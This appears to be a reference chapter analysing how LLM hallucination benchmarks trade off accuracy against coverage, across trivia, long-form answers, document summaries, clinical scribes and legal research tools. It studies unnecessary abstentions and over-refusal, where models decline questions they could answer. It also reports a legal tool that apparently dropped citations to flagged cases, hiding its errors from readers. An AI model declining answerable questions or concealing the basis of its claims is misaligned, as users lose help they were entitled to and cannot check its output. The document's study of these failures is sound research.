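A developer who raises the confidence threshold by trial and error can't tell how likely the next answer is to contain an error. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed conformal factuality, which removes low-confidence claims and sets the threshold using a sample of checked answers. For each answer in the sample, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every incorrect claim. If the developer then uses a threshold high enough for 90% of the sample, a new answer of the same kind has about a 90% chance of being free of errors.

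The guarantee limits fabrication but does not ensure coverage. A weak model can satisfy it by deleting almost everything, because an empty answer is also free of errors.

Goren and colleagues apply the same idea to individual claims. For each claim in a sample, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version is correct, then choose the threshold that should meet a target error rate. With 30% of the prompts as the sample and 100 repeats per model, average error rates were close to the target. Thresholds chosen on LongFact worked less well on biographies, but error rates still roughly followed the targets. The theory treats new claims as interchangeable with those in the sample. Claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so error rates may vary more in practice than the theory allows.

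### Recall over the questions a model knows

Tests with short questions can measure more directly how many correct answers a model loses by being cautious. *Do I Really Know?* calls an abstention unnecessary if the model knew the answer. When researchers train a model to be more cautious, they can estimate the number of unnecessary abstentions, R⁻, by counting the questions that the original model answered correctly and the trained one declines. Recall is then C/(C + R⁻), where C is the number of correct answers.

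The table shows why this matters, using results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Knowledge probing trains a model to decline questions that it previously got wrong. Self-consistency samples several answers and declines if they disagree. VeriFY, introduced in *Do I Really Know?*, trains the model to ask itself a related question, answer the original again and decline if its two answers conflict.

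| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined unnecessarily | Declined appropriately | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5% | 40.5% | not known | not known | 57.8% | not known |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 38.5% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 40.6% | 42.8% | 89.6% | 26.8% |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 8.3% | 28.0% | 78.5% | 85.7% |

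Self-consistency has by far the fewest wrong answers and the highest precision. But it answers only about one question in six, and nearly half of its abstentions are on questions the original model got right. Neither the hallucination rate nor the number of abstentions shows that so many were unnecessary.

VeriFY's much higher recall doesn't prove that it recognizes its errors better, because it also answers more questions. Knowledge probing gives 16.5 points fewer right answers than VeriFY and 8 points fewer wrong ones. Wrong answers therefore make up about 33% of the difference, compared with 21.5% of all VeriFY's answers. A model trained with VeriFY could probably match knowledge probing by raising its threshold for answering, so the two methods may offer much the same trade-off between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones.

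On a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency and one version of VeriFY had almost equal answer rates. Self-consistency answered 85.3% of the questions and got 11.3% of all questions wrong. The VeriFY version answered 84.7% and got 10.0% of all questions wrong, with slightly more right answers. VeriFY's curve seems slightly lower at that point.

The list of known questions is also imperfect. The original Gemma-2-9B got 77.0% of the questions right. This version of VeriFY declined some of those, amounting to 4.5% of all questions, which leaves at most 72.5%. It got 74.7% right, so at least 2.2% of all questions were ones it got right and the original had missed. Some of the original's correct answers will also have been lucky guesses. The method also needs a shared starting model, so it can't settle a comparison between products from different companies.

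### Making a model answer what it declined

Researchers who lack a shared starting model can repeat the questions a model declined and require an answer. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, few of its additional answers were right, so most of its abstentions were justified. Other tests have found more cases in which a model declined a question it could have answered correctly.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on questions with two possible answers plus an "Unknown" option. When researchers reran the questions that models had answered "Unknown" without that option, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The study concludes that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer.

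That conclusion is stronger than the 66% figure supports. If a model knew 32% of these answers and guessed the rest with a 50% chance of success, it would score 66%, and about two thirds of the abstentions would have been on questions it didn't know the answer to. Even if the model had a 66% chance on every question, declining would still be right when a wrong answer does more than about twice as much harm as a right one does good.

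The study also prompted models to explain their abstentions. The explanations described the question as unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, including many in which the model then answered correctly. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it could have answered correctly.

A single forced run shows what a model withheld at one level of caution. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a design that can trace more of the curve. In the first pass, the prompts vary in how strongly they encourage refusal and in how many examples they include where the right response is to decline. In the second pass, the model must answer every question it refused. The different prompts produce several answer rates for the same model, and the forced answers add the end of the curve, where it attempts every question. The method does not need access to confidence scores,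 so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an added option not to answer. This made it possible to check each abstention against the model's earlier answer. In the second phase, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. The warning itself could increase abstentions, so the number of unnecessary abstentions may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

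General caution and better judgment can also look different if some questions truly have no available answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) presents multiple-choice questions on Arctic science in two versions, each with an option to abstain. In one version a correct answer is available, and in the other a wrong option has replaced it. Its researchers put both versions of 194 questions to eight models, three times each. A model that merely becomes more cautious should abstain more often on both versions. One that has become better at recognizing when no option is right should abstain more often only when the correct answer is missing. (Spotting that every option is wrong takes knowledge of the subject, so this tests something slightly different from admitting ignorance.)

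A model's knowledge and its ability to recognize when it can't answer can change separately. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on many kinds of unanswerable questions, reports that larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training and prompting models to reason raised their accuracy but made them worse at abstaining. The models tested are old, and newer ones may behave differently, but a rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has also become better at abstaining.

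### HALT: training a model to stop where its knowledge ends

Developers can also train models to withhold uncertain claims in long answers. In *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026) split a model's answers into fragments, remove the incorrect ones and train the model on the rest. In mathematics, medicine and coding, where one step may depend on another, they instead cut the answer at the first error and add "Unsure from here".

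*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, a 2025 preprint, reports training a single Llama3-70B model for all of these subjects and for biographies. The share of the model's fragments that were correct rose from 51% with standard training to 87%. According to the abstract, the model kept 53% of the completeness of standard training. In absolute terms, it supplied 25% of the fragments that full answers would need.

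These figures imply that for every 100 fragments wanted, the standard model would produce about 47 correct and 45 incorrect ones, and the HALT model about 25 correct and 4 incorrect. The HALT model therefore loses about one correct fragment for every two incorrect ones it avoids. These are estimates from averages over four subjects, but they show that the rise to 87% came with a large loss of coverage.

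The preprint includes a useful control, which cuts fragments from the end of ordinary answers until they are as short as HALT's on average. It also measures completeness against both the number of fragments in a full answer and the number that the original model got right. The second measure resembles recall over known questions. The table gives the resulting F1 scores, which combine completeness and correctness, for Llama3-70B models trained on each subject separately.

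| Subject | Full answer: standard | Trimmed | HALT | What the model got right: standard | Trimmed | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Medicine | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Coding | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On biographies, HALT clearly beats trimming the ends of answers, so the model must have some skill at choosing which facts to leave out. In medicine, trimming does just as well. The test counts everything after the first error as wrong, so trimming removes many errors without any judgment about which claims are doubtful.

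The choice of target matters even more. HALT noticeably outperforms standard training only on biographies when the target is a full answer, but it does better in every subject except medicine, where the scores are nearly equal, when the target is what the original model got right. The training makes better use of the model's limited knowledge, but it often gives no more help to a reader who needs a complete solution.

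The preprint also tests marking doubtful fragments as uncertain instead of removing them. Ignoring the marked fragments improves correctness about as much as HALT does, while reading them all gives about the same completeness as standard training. Readers can then decide how much doubt to accept, which seems preferable when they can check the fragments.

### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues, whose tests of Binary RAR are in the previous section, apply the same selection to a model's reasoning. Their model labels each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable before it writes the final answer. To create training examples, they checked the claims in each step against search results and had GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely only on the reliable steps. They then used a larger model to further train smaller ones.

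The table shows averages over five tests of long answers, with recall measured against a target of K supported claims, as in F1@K.

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware, then taught by a larger model | 69.7% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Calibration-aware | 70.4% | 79.0% |

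Qwen3-8B gains about 10 points of precision but loses 3 to 6 points of recall. Llama-3.1-8B gains both precision and recall, which deletion alone can't explain. But Luo and colleagues first had to teach the Llama models to reason, which may account for part of the gain.

The loss of coverage is probably larger than the recall figures indicate, because the final answers became 56% to 63% shorter. If the number of claims from Qwen3-8B fell in proportion to its 63% reduction in length, it would make less than half as many supported claims as before, even with the rise in precision. Recall is capped at K supported claims, so it barely falls when the original answers contain far more than K. Luo and colleagues conclude that any loss of information is minimal, but their measure cannot show this because of the cap. Some of the missing text was surely padding, and counting supported claims before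 and after would show how much.

Their separate figures for precision and recall clear up the earlier puzzle about Binary RAR. On biographies, their version of the training changed Qwen3-8B's precision from 30.7% to 29.6% and its recall from 65.2% to 66.1%. Both measures hardly changed, so the model had not given up correct claims to reduce errors.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the labels affect the answer by switching some of them at random. Relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse change made them shorter. The labels therefore control how much the model says, much as a confidence threshold does. They also matched the factual accuracy of the steps better than the judgments of an untrained model of the same size did, so at least some of the gain in precision probably comes from better recognition of errors.

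## Summaries of a supplied document: counting omissions as well as inventions

Nobody can list everything a good biography should contain, so most scores for open-ended answers measure recall against a target number of claims. Coverage is easier to measure when the model is given a document. Everything the model may state is in the document, and an evaluator can list the facts a good answer needs before any model writes one, then count omissions as well as inventions.

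Someone has to choose which of the document's facts belong on the list, however. A report might contain 60 claims, and a good summary only ten of them.

Without such a list, an incomplete summary can look reliable. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* compared summaries of intensive-care records by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2. Evaluators found four hallucinations in GPT-4's summaries and none in the others. But the other two systems wrote less complete summaries, and the study attributes their lack of hallucinations to stating fewer facts.

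### FACTS Grounding

Google's benchmark FACTS Grounding tries to remove evasive answers before it looks for invented content. As Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, explain, it has 1,719 examples, 860 of them public and 859 private. Each example pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request, such as to summarize it or answer a question about it, and tells the model to use nothing but the document. The original version judged answers in two stages:

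1. Three language models decided whether the answer sufficiently addressed the request. If all three said no, the answer counted as inaccurate whatever it contained.
2. Each of the three then checked whether the document supported every claim that needed support. A single unsupported claim failed the whole answer.

The final score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over the judges.

The first stage exists because a vague answer is easy to ground. In one example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user supplies a financial report and asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this, so the answer would pass the second stage even though it gives no reasons.

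Disqualifying such answers lowered the average scores of the nine models tested by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost the most, going from 85.8% to 82.9%, and dropped from first place to second.

The judges' test results suggest that they missed most evasive answers, so these small changes don't establish that few answers were evasive. On 450 labelled answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 37% of the evasive ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 26% and GPT-4o 19%. These figures assume that the reported error rates treat evasive answers as the positive class, which Jacovi and colleagues don't specify. The opposite reading would have the three judges jointly rejecting at least 17% of good answers, which doesn't fit such small changes in the scores. Since all three must agree to reject an answer, together they can't catch more of the evasive ones than GPT-4o does alone. Jacovi and colleagues chose this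 rule to remove only the worst answers and keep the focus on grounding. An answer that covers half of what the user needed will therefore usually pass.

The second stage also favours short answers, as all-or-nothing rewards do in training. Suppose one model makes 10 claims per answer, 98% of them grounded, and another makes 30 claims, 99% of them grounded. If errors are independent, 82% of the first model's answers will be free of unsupported claims, but only 74% of the second's. The second model gets the lower score even though it is more precise and makes three times as many claims. An answer with one unsupported date also gets the same verdict as one that is entirely invented.

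### The standings and what they leave open

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with the same prompts but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) followed, too close together to rank. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%.

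GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The published score doesn't show whether it invented more, wrote longer answers with more chances for an error, or gave more answers that the first stage disqualified.

The absolute scores are also rough. Cheng and colleagues tested the new judges on 320 answers that people had rated. By the published figures, GPT-5 rejected about 27% of the answers people had rated fully grounded, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. At those rates, a flawless model would score about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may be closer to the ceiling than its 74.2% suggests. The judges also passed between a third and a half of the answers people had rated ungrounded, so a model with an error in every answer would score about 42%, but OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Either the judges are stricter with some models' writing than with others', or the first stage disqualified many of o3's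 answers.

The same suite includes an image question-answering test that reports coverage separately. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked the essential ones. For a question about what a pictured locomotive is and what year it was introduced, for example, the essential facts are its name and the year. A judge model then gives separate verdicts on whether the answer includes the essential facts and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge.

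Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly equal overall scores, passing both tests on 46.1% and 44.1% of questions respectively. Gemini covered the essential facts more often (68.4% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (64.7% against 57.3%). Cheng and colleagues describe the Gemini models as more oriented towards recall and the GPT models towards precision. FACTS Grounding could also show such differences if its developers listed the essential facts for each document.

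### PIC-Bench: giving the model the list

He et al. avoid the problem of choosing the facts by giving the model a list of them. Their benchmark, PIC-Bench, contains about 1,200 requests adapted from existing datasets, each with a list of claims. The model must use every claim in the full setting, which covers six of the eight tasks, and may choose the relevant ones in the partial setting. It may not add claims in either setting. One of the two partial tasks uses requests from FACTS Grounding, and in the other the model summarizes BBC news articles in 20 to 25 words.

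A language model splits each response into claims and compares them with the list. Precision is the share of the response's claims that the list supports, and recall is the share of the list's claims that the response includes. F1 combines the two as F1@K does for biographies, with K set to the length of the list, so nobody has to guess how many claims are enough. F1 alone doesn't distinguish omissions from inventions. Given a list of 20 claims, F1 is 89% both for a response that includes 16 and adds nothing (100% precision, 80% recall) and for one that includes all 20 and adds 5 unsupported ones (80% precision, 100% recall).

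The best-known finding from PIC-Bench is that even leading models hallucinated in over 70% of their outputs. This figure is the share of full-setting responses without a perfect F1 score, so it includes a response that leaves out one claim of 50 and adds nothing. He and colleagues count omissions as a form of hallucination, so the figure is consistent with their definition, but it doesn't measure how often the models added unsupported content.

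The partial setting comes closer to one because it doesn't penalize omissions. About 32% of GPT-4o's responses and 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's contained at least one unsupported claim. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

The share of perfect responses also depends heavily on the length of the list. GPT-4o's F1 was 93.9% on simple explanations, which averaged 12.5 claims, and 91.9% on biographies of less famous people, which averaged 50.5. But 47.3% of its explanations were perfect, compared with 7.7% of its biographies.

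### Training against both errors

He and colleagues also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on this task. They started with an existing response and a list of claims extracted from it or from its source document. They then deleted some of the claims at random and had the model write a second response from the shorter list. The second response is worse when judged against the full list, because it omits claims, but better when judged against the shorter list, because the first response includes claims that aren't on it. The same two responses can therefore be used to train a model either not to omit claims or not to invent them, whereas a reward for precision alone only trains it not to invent them. The researchers chose which of the two to train for based on how much worse the response answered the request after the deletion.

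The trained model is called PIC-LM. In the table, "perfect" means an F1 of 100% in the full setting and a precision of 100% in the partial setting.

| Model | F1, full setting | Perfect, full setting | Precision, partial setting | Perfect, partial setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| PIC-LM | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |
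| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.4% | 16.3% | 86.2% | 65.2% |

Saying less can't explain the rise in F1 from 69.1% to 91.0%. For a single response, an F1 of 91% requires precision and recall of at least 83% each, so a model can't reach it by dropping many claims. A model could get a perfect F1 by copying out the list, but ratings from a separate judge model rule that out. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well each response followed the request, copied lists averaged 2.0, the original model 3.75 and PIC-LM 3.92.

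Nearly half of the improvement comes from one unusual task, in which the list credits a famous person's work to someone else, such as *War and Peace* to James Clerk Maxwell. Llama's F1 on this task rose from 23.7% to 81.0% with training. Its average F1 on the other five tasks still rose from 78.2% to 93.0%.

The same task lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average from 83% to 69%, because Claude usually refused to write these false biographies and its F1 there was close to zero. PIC-Bench counts such a refusal as a failure to include the claims. Many users would prefer the refusal, although a novelist who wanted an alternative history would not.

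In the partial setting, PIC-LM had higher average precision than GPT-4o but fewer perfect responses. Its unsupported claims were apparently spread over more responses, with fewer in each. This pattern matters to a reader who needs a whole summary to be free of errors.

The partial setting does not measure recall, because nobody has marked which claims each request calls for. A summary that repeats a single claim from the list would have perfect precision. PIC-Bench therefore measures omissions when the model must rewrite everything, but not in an ordinary summary, where the model chooses what to leave out.

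### Omissions in clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, and both omissions and inventions in that note can harm a patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Several of the researchers work at Tortus AI, according to the preprint, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product.

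One study included 18 experiments, each with 25 transcripts of primary care consultations, that varied the prompts and other steps used to produce notes with a 2023 version of GPT-4. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

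| Error | Sentences affected | Rate | Major | Per note (calculated) | Major, per note (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 (44%) | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 (17%) | 3.8 | 0.64 |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them understates how much more common omissions were. The omission rate is about 2.3 times the hallucination rate, but the average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. Hallucinations were more likely to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

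The omission rate of 3.45% is a share of all sentences in the transcript, including greetings, repetitions and other remarks that no note should contain. Subtracting it from 100% therefore doesn't give recall, the share of relevant sentences that the notes captured. If only a quarter of the sentences were clinically relevant, for example, the notes missed about 14% of those. Calculating recall would require the number of relevant sentences, which the published rates do not include.

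Both rates are averages over good and bad prompts. In one experiment, the model listed facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. That experiment alone produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The table compares this change with others by the number of errors in 25 notes.

| Change | Major hallucinations | All hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
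| Structured prompt, then with revised style instructions | 4 → 1 | not given | 24 → 10 | 114 → 74 |
| Structured prompt, then with facts extracted first | 4 → 25 | 9 → 54 | 24 → 47 | 114 → 188 |
| First and last prompts for notes in a fixed data format | not given | 4 → 3 | 61 → 0 | 130 → 54 |

Hallucinations and omissions rose or fell together in all three comparisons, so none of these changes reduced hallucinations while increasing omissions. The revised instructions asked for more detail, including exact quantities, every medicine with its dose, and important negative findings such as the absence of a fever. Extracting facts first made both errors much more common, although it seems a sensible precaution against invention.

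In the last row, hallucinations fell from 4 to 3 while omissions fell from 191 to 54, so a report that gave only hallucinations would show almost no progress. The two counts can also move in opposite directions. Asgari and colleagues' prompt with revised style instructions produced fewer omissions than their original prompt but slightly more hallucinations, though most of the new ones were minor.

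A fall from four major hallucinations to one across only 25 transcripts could easily be chance, and the researchers tuned their prompts on the same transcripts they tested on. The fall from 61 major omissions to none is much harder to dismiss.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that a model given carefully designed prompts can make fewer errors than human note-takers. They cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions. But they compare these totals with only the major errors in their own best experiments. With minor omissions included, the best structured prompt left 3.4 omissions per note and the best fixed-format prompt left 2.2. These figures still favour the model, but by a smaller margin, and the two studies used different reviewers.

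*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports fewer hallucinations and fewer omissions in a related task, recommending stroke treatment. A system of several cooperating models had a hallucination rate of 20.6%, against 33.6% for single models, and an omission rate of 24.5%, against 38.5%. Since both rates were lower, leaving things out can't be the main reason the system hallucinated less.

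### Commercial scribes

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven commercial products on eight consultations performed by actors. They compared each summary with a checked transcript and had four doctors rate the severity of every error from 1 to 5.

| Error | Share of all errors | Rated 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
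| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

Here a factual inaccuracy contradicts the consultation, for example by recording one week of symptoms instead of one year, while a hallucination adds something nobody discussed. Both were over three times as likely as an omission to be rated 4 or higher. However, omissions were so common that they made up 60% of the errors rated that high. This agrees with the results for GPT-4, even though the products, consultations and reviewers were different.

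Longer summaries didn't have significantly fewer errors in total or fewer severe ones. Draper and colleagues reasonably take this as a warning not to equate length with quality. But their test combines all three kinds of error, so it doesn't show that length has no effect on coverage. If longer summaries omitted less and invented more, the two effects could cancel out.

### Who decides that an omission matters

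Comparing a note with the transcript shows which details are missing, but someone has to judge whether a detail was relevant enough for its omission to count as an error. In both clinical studies, the researchers and the doctors they recruited made that judgment. Draper and colleagues found that the products often left out psychosocial details, such as stress at work or a fear of dementia, and that the doctors rated some of these omissions as severe. A patient might well consider the fear of dementia the main reason for the visit, but patients did not rate the errors. The researchers had, however, consulted a public and patient group about the study's design.

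Turning ratings into a score also takes judgment, and Draper and colleagues use two scales. On the linear scale, an error with severity w counts as w points, so one error of severity 4 is as bad as two of severity 2. On the exponential scale, it counts as e^w − e points, so one error of severity 4 is as bad as about eleven of severity 2. Compared with a product that occasionally invents a diagnosis, one that often leaves out small details could rank lower on the linear scale and higher on the exponential scale.

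Asgari and colleagues note that a summary has to leave things out, and that how much it should omit depends on the context and the reader. A specialist who receives a referral may need the full history of one symptom, while the patient's own doctor may need only the new prescription. Leaving out that history could therefore be a major omission in a summary for the specialist but desirable in one for the patient's doctor.

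Research published in 2026 has begun to treat this as a problem of method. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* describes a project at Ghent University Hospital in which experts helped design the evaluation before any summaries were assessed, on the grounds that automated scores often miss clinical relevance and safety. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients from the model's errors. It also reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches the rate Asgari and colleagues found in notes that had nine omissions for every hallucination.

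## Answers that must cite sources: legal research tools and HalluHard

A reader can check a summary against the document it summarizes, but a legal research tool has to find and cite its own sources. Citations help a lawyer check the answer, but the tool may cite a case that doesn't exist, or a real case that doesn't support what it wrote.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research from Thomson Reuters. Each tool searches a legal database and passes the results to a language model, which writes the answer. They also tested GPT-4, which had to answer without search results.

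The set has 80 general legal questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 that rest on a false premise. One false-premise question asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test, so they couldn't select them based on the results.

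They graded every response by hand. A response is incorrect if it contains any false statement, and a refusal if it declines or says nothing relevant. Otherwise it is correct, even if it covers only part of the question. The graders then checked the citations of the correct responses:

- A grounded response cites valid, applicable legal sources for its key statements.
- A misgrounded response cites a source that doesn't support the statement or doesn't apply, for example because a later court overruled it.
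- An ungrounded response leaves a key statement without a citation.

Magesh and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and accurate if it is correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded responses count as incomplete. An ungrounded response here makes a true statement without a citation, which is a narrower meaning than "ungrounded" has in the rest of this reference.

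### The same hallucination rate, a third of the accurate answers

The table gives the number of responses of each type. Each accurate count is 202 minus the other two counts, and the last column excludes incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 34 (17%) | 37 (18%) | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 34 (17%) | 128 (63%) | 46% |
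| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 66 (33%) | 51 (25%) | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 87 (43%) | 17 (8%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same number of questions, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Its complete answers were accurate about four times in five, compared with little more than half the time for Ask Practical Law AI. When Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, announced an early version of the results, it gave one hallucination figure for both tools, "more than 17%". A lawyer who read only that figure would have no reason to prefer either tool.

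Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on 53 fewer questions than GPT-4, for nearly opposite reasons. The formula that split the fall in ChatGPT's incorrect claims into a volume part and a precision part also applies here if complete answers replace claims. Giving fewer complete answers accounts for about 13% of the difference for Lexis+ AI and about 97% for Ask Practical Law AI. The baseline is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it decline less often.

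The extreme case is a group of 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision treated an earlier one. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on none of them, but its responses to all 20 were incomplete. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight and answered eight accurately.

Westlaw's tool performs worse than its hallucination rate suggests. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) charts hallucination rates for Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4, and concludes that the specialized tools substantially outperform general-purpose models. That holds for Lexis+ AI, which gave 33 more accurate answers than GPT-4 and 53 fewer hallucinated ones, but 20 more incomplete ones. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 21 fewer questions than GPT-4 but also gave 13 fewer accurate answers, even though it could search a database of case law and GPT-4 could not.

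Response length explains part of Westlaw's hallucination rate. Excluding refusals, its responses averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement makes the whole response count as hallucinated. If errors are independent and evenly spread through the text, cutting Westlaw's answers to the length of Lexis+ AI's would lower its rate among complete answers from 44% to about 30%, closing somewhat more than half of the gap between the two tools. Length doesn't explain Ask Practical Law AI's rate, which was the highest of the three even though its responses were the shortest.

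These labels don't measure how much is missing within an answer, because a correct, cited answer counts as accurate even if it omits part of the relevant law. The labels also depend on judgment. When a fourth evaluator independently labelled 48 responses, 85% of those labels matched the final ones.

### Real cases that don't support the answer

When a user asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI cited a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. In another answer, it described a California rule on car searches as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

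A lawyer who checks only whether the cited case exists would accept both answers. To find the error, the lawyer must read the case and know whether it still applies. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

The tools also failed for different reasons. The researchers compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved, and judged that poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after it had found relevant cases. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

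Under these definitions, a tool can lower its hallucination rate by citing less. A response that supports a true statement with a bad citation counts as hallucinated, but deleting the citation makes it merely incomplete. Westlaw's tool may have done something similar with overruled cases. It sometimes repeated a statement from such a case without citing it, and the researchers suspect that it suppressed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law. Where the statement was false, the response still counted as hallucinated, but the reader no longer had the citation that would have exposed the error.

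### What the companies promised

LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". When it released a second version of its tool after the test, it said it did not promise perfection, only that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. This is the narrower claim that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

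Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, then granted access after the first results were public. Those results therefore covered only the company's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by its own lawyers, not case law. Magesh and colleagues accept that this explains why so many of the tool's responses were incomplete, but note that Thomson Reuters markets the articles for general legal research. The limited source material is a good reason for the tool to decline some questions, but it does less to excuse getting nearly half of the complete answers wrong.

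The set is also harder than a lawyer's ordinary work. The researchers acknowledge this and say they weren't estimating how often the tools hallucinate in practice. They were testing the claim that searching a database had solved the problem, and a difficult set is enough to refute that claim.

The scores are now outdated. According to LLRX, the tests are from 2024, and newer generations of models have tended to hallucinate less. Anyone testing the second version of Lexis+ AI would also need to publish all three counts.

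### HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a benchmark for general-purpose models that reuses some of the Stanford questions. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the model's first two answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers. All questions except those on coding come with an instruction to support factual statements with in-text citations.

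A judge model extracts the cited claims from each answer, searches the web for the sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as cited and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim is a hallucination. For example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA to support the statement that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it doesn't support the claim, because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

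The hallucination rate is the share of extracted, verifiable claims that fail the check. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three subjects that require citations and checked five randomly chosen claims per answer. For coding, they instead counted the share of answers with at least one nonexistent package, bad installation command or invented function.

The table shows the published results for the two models tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

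| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
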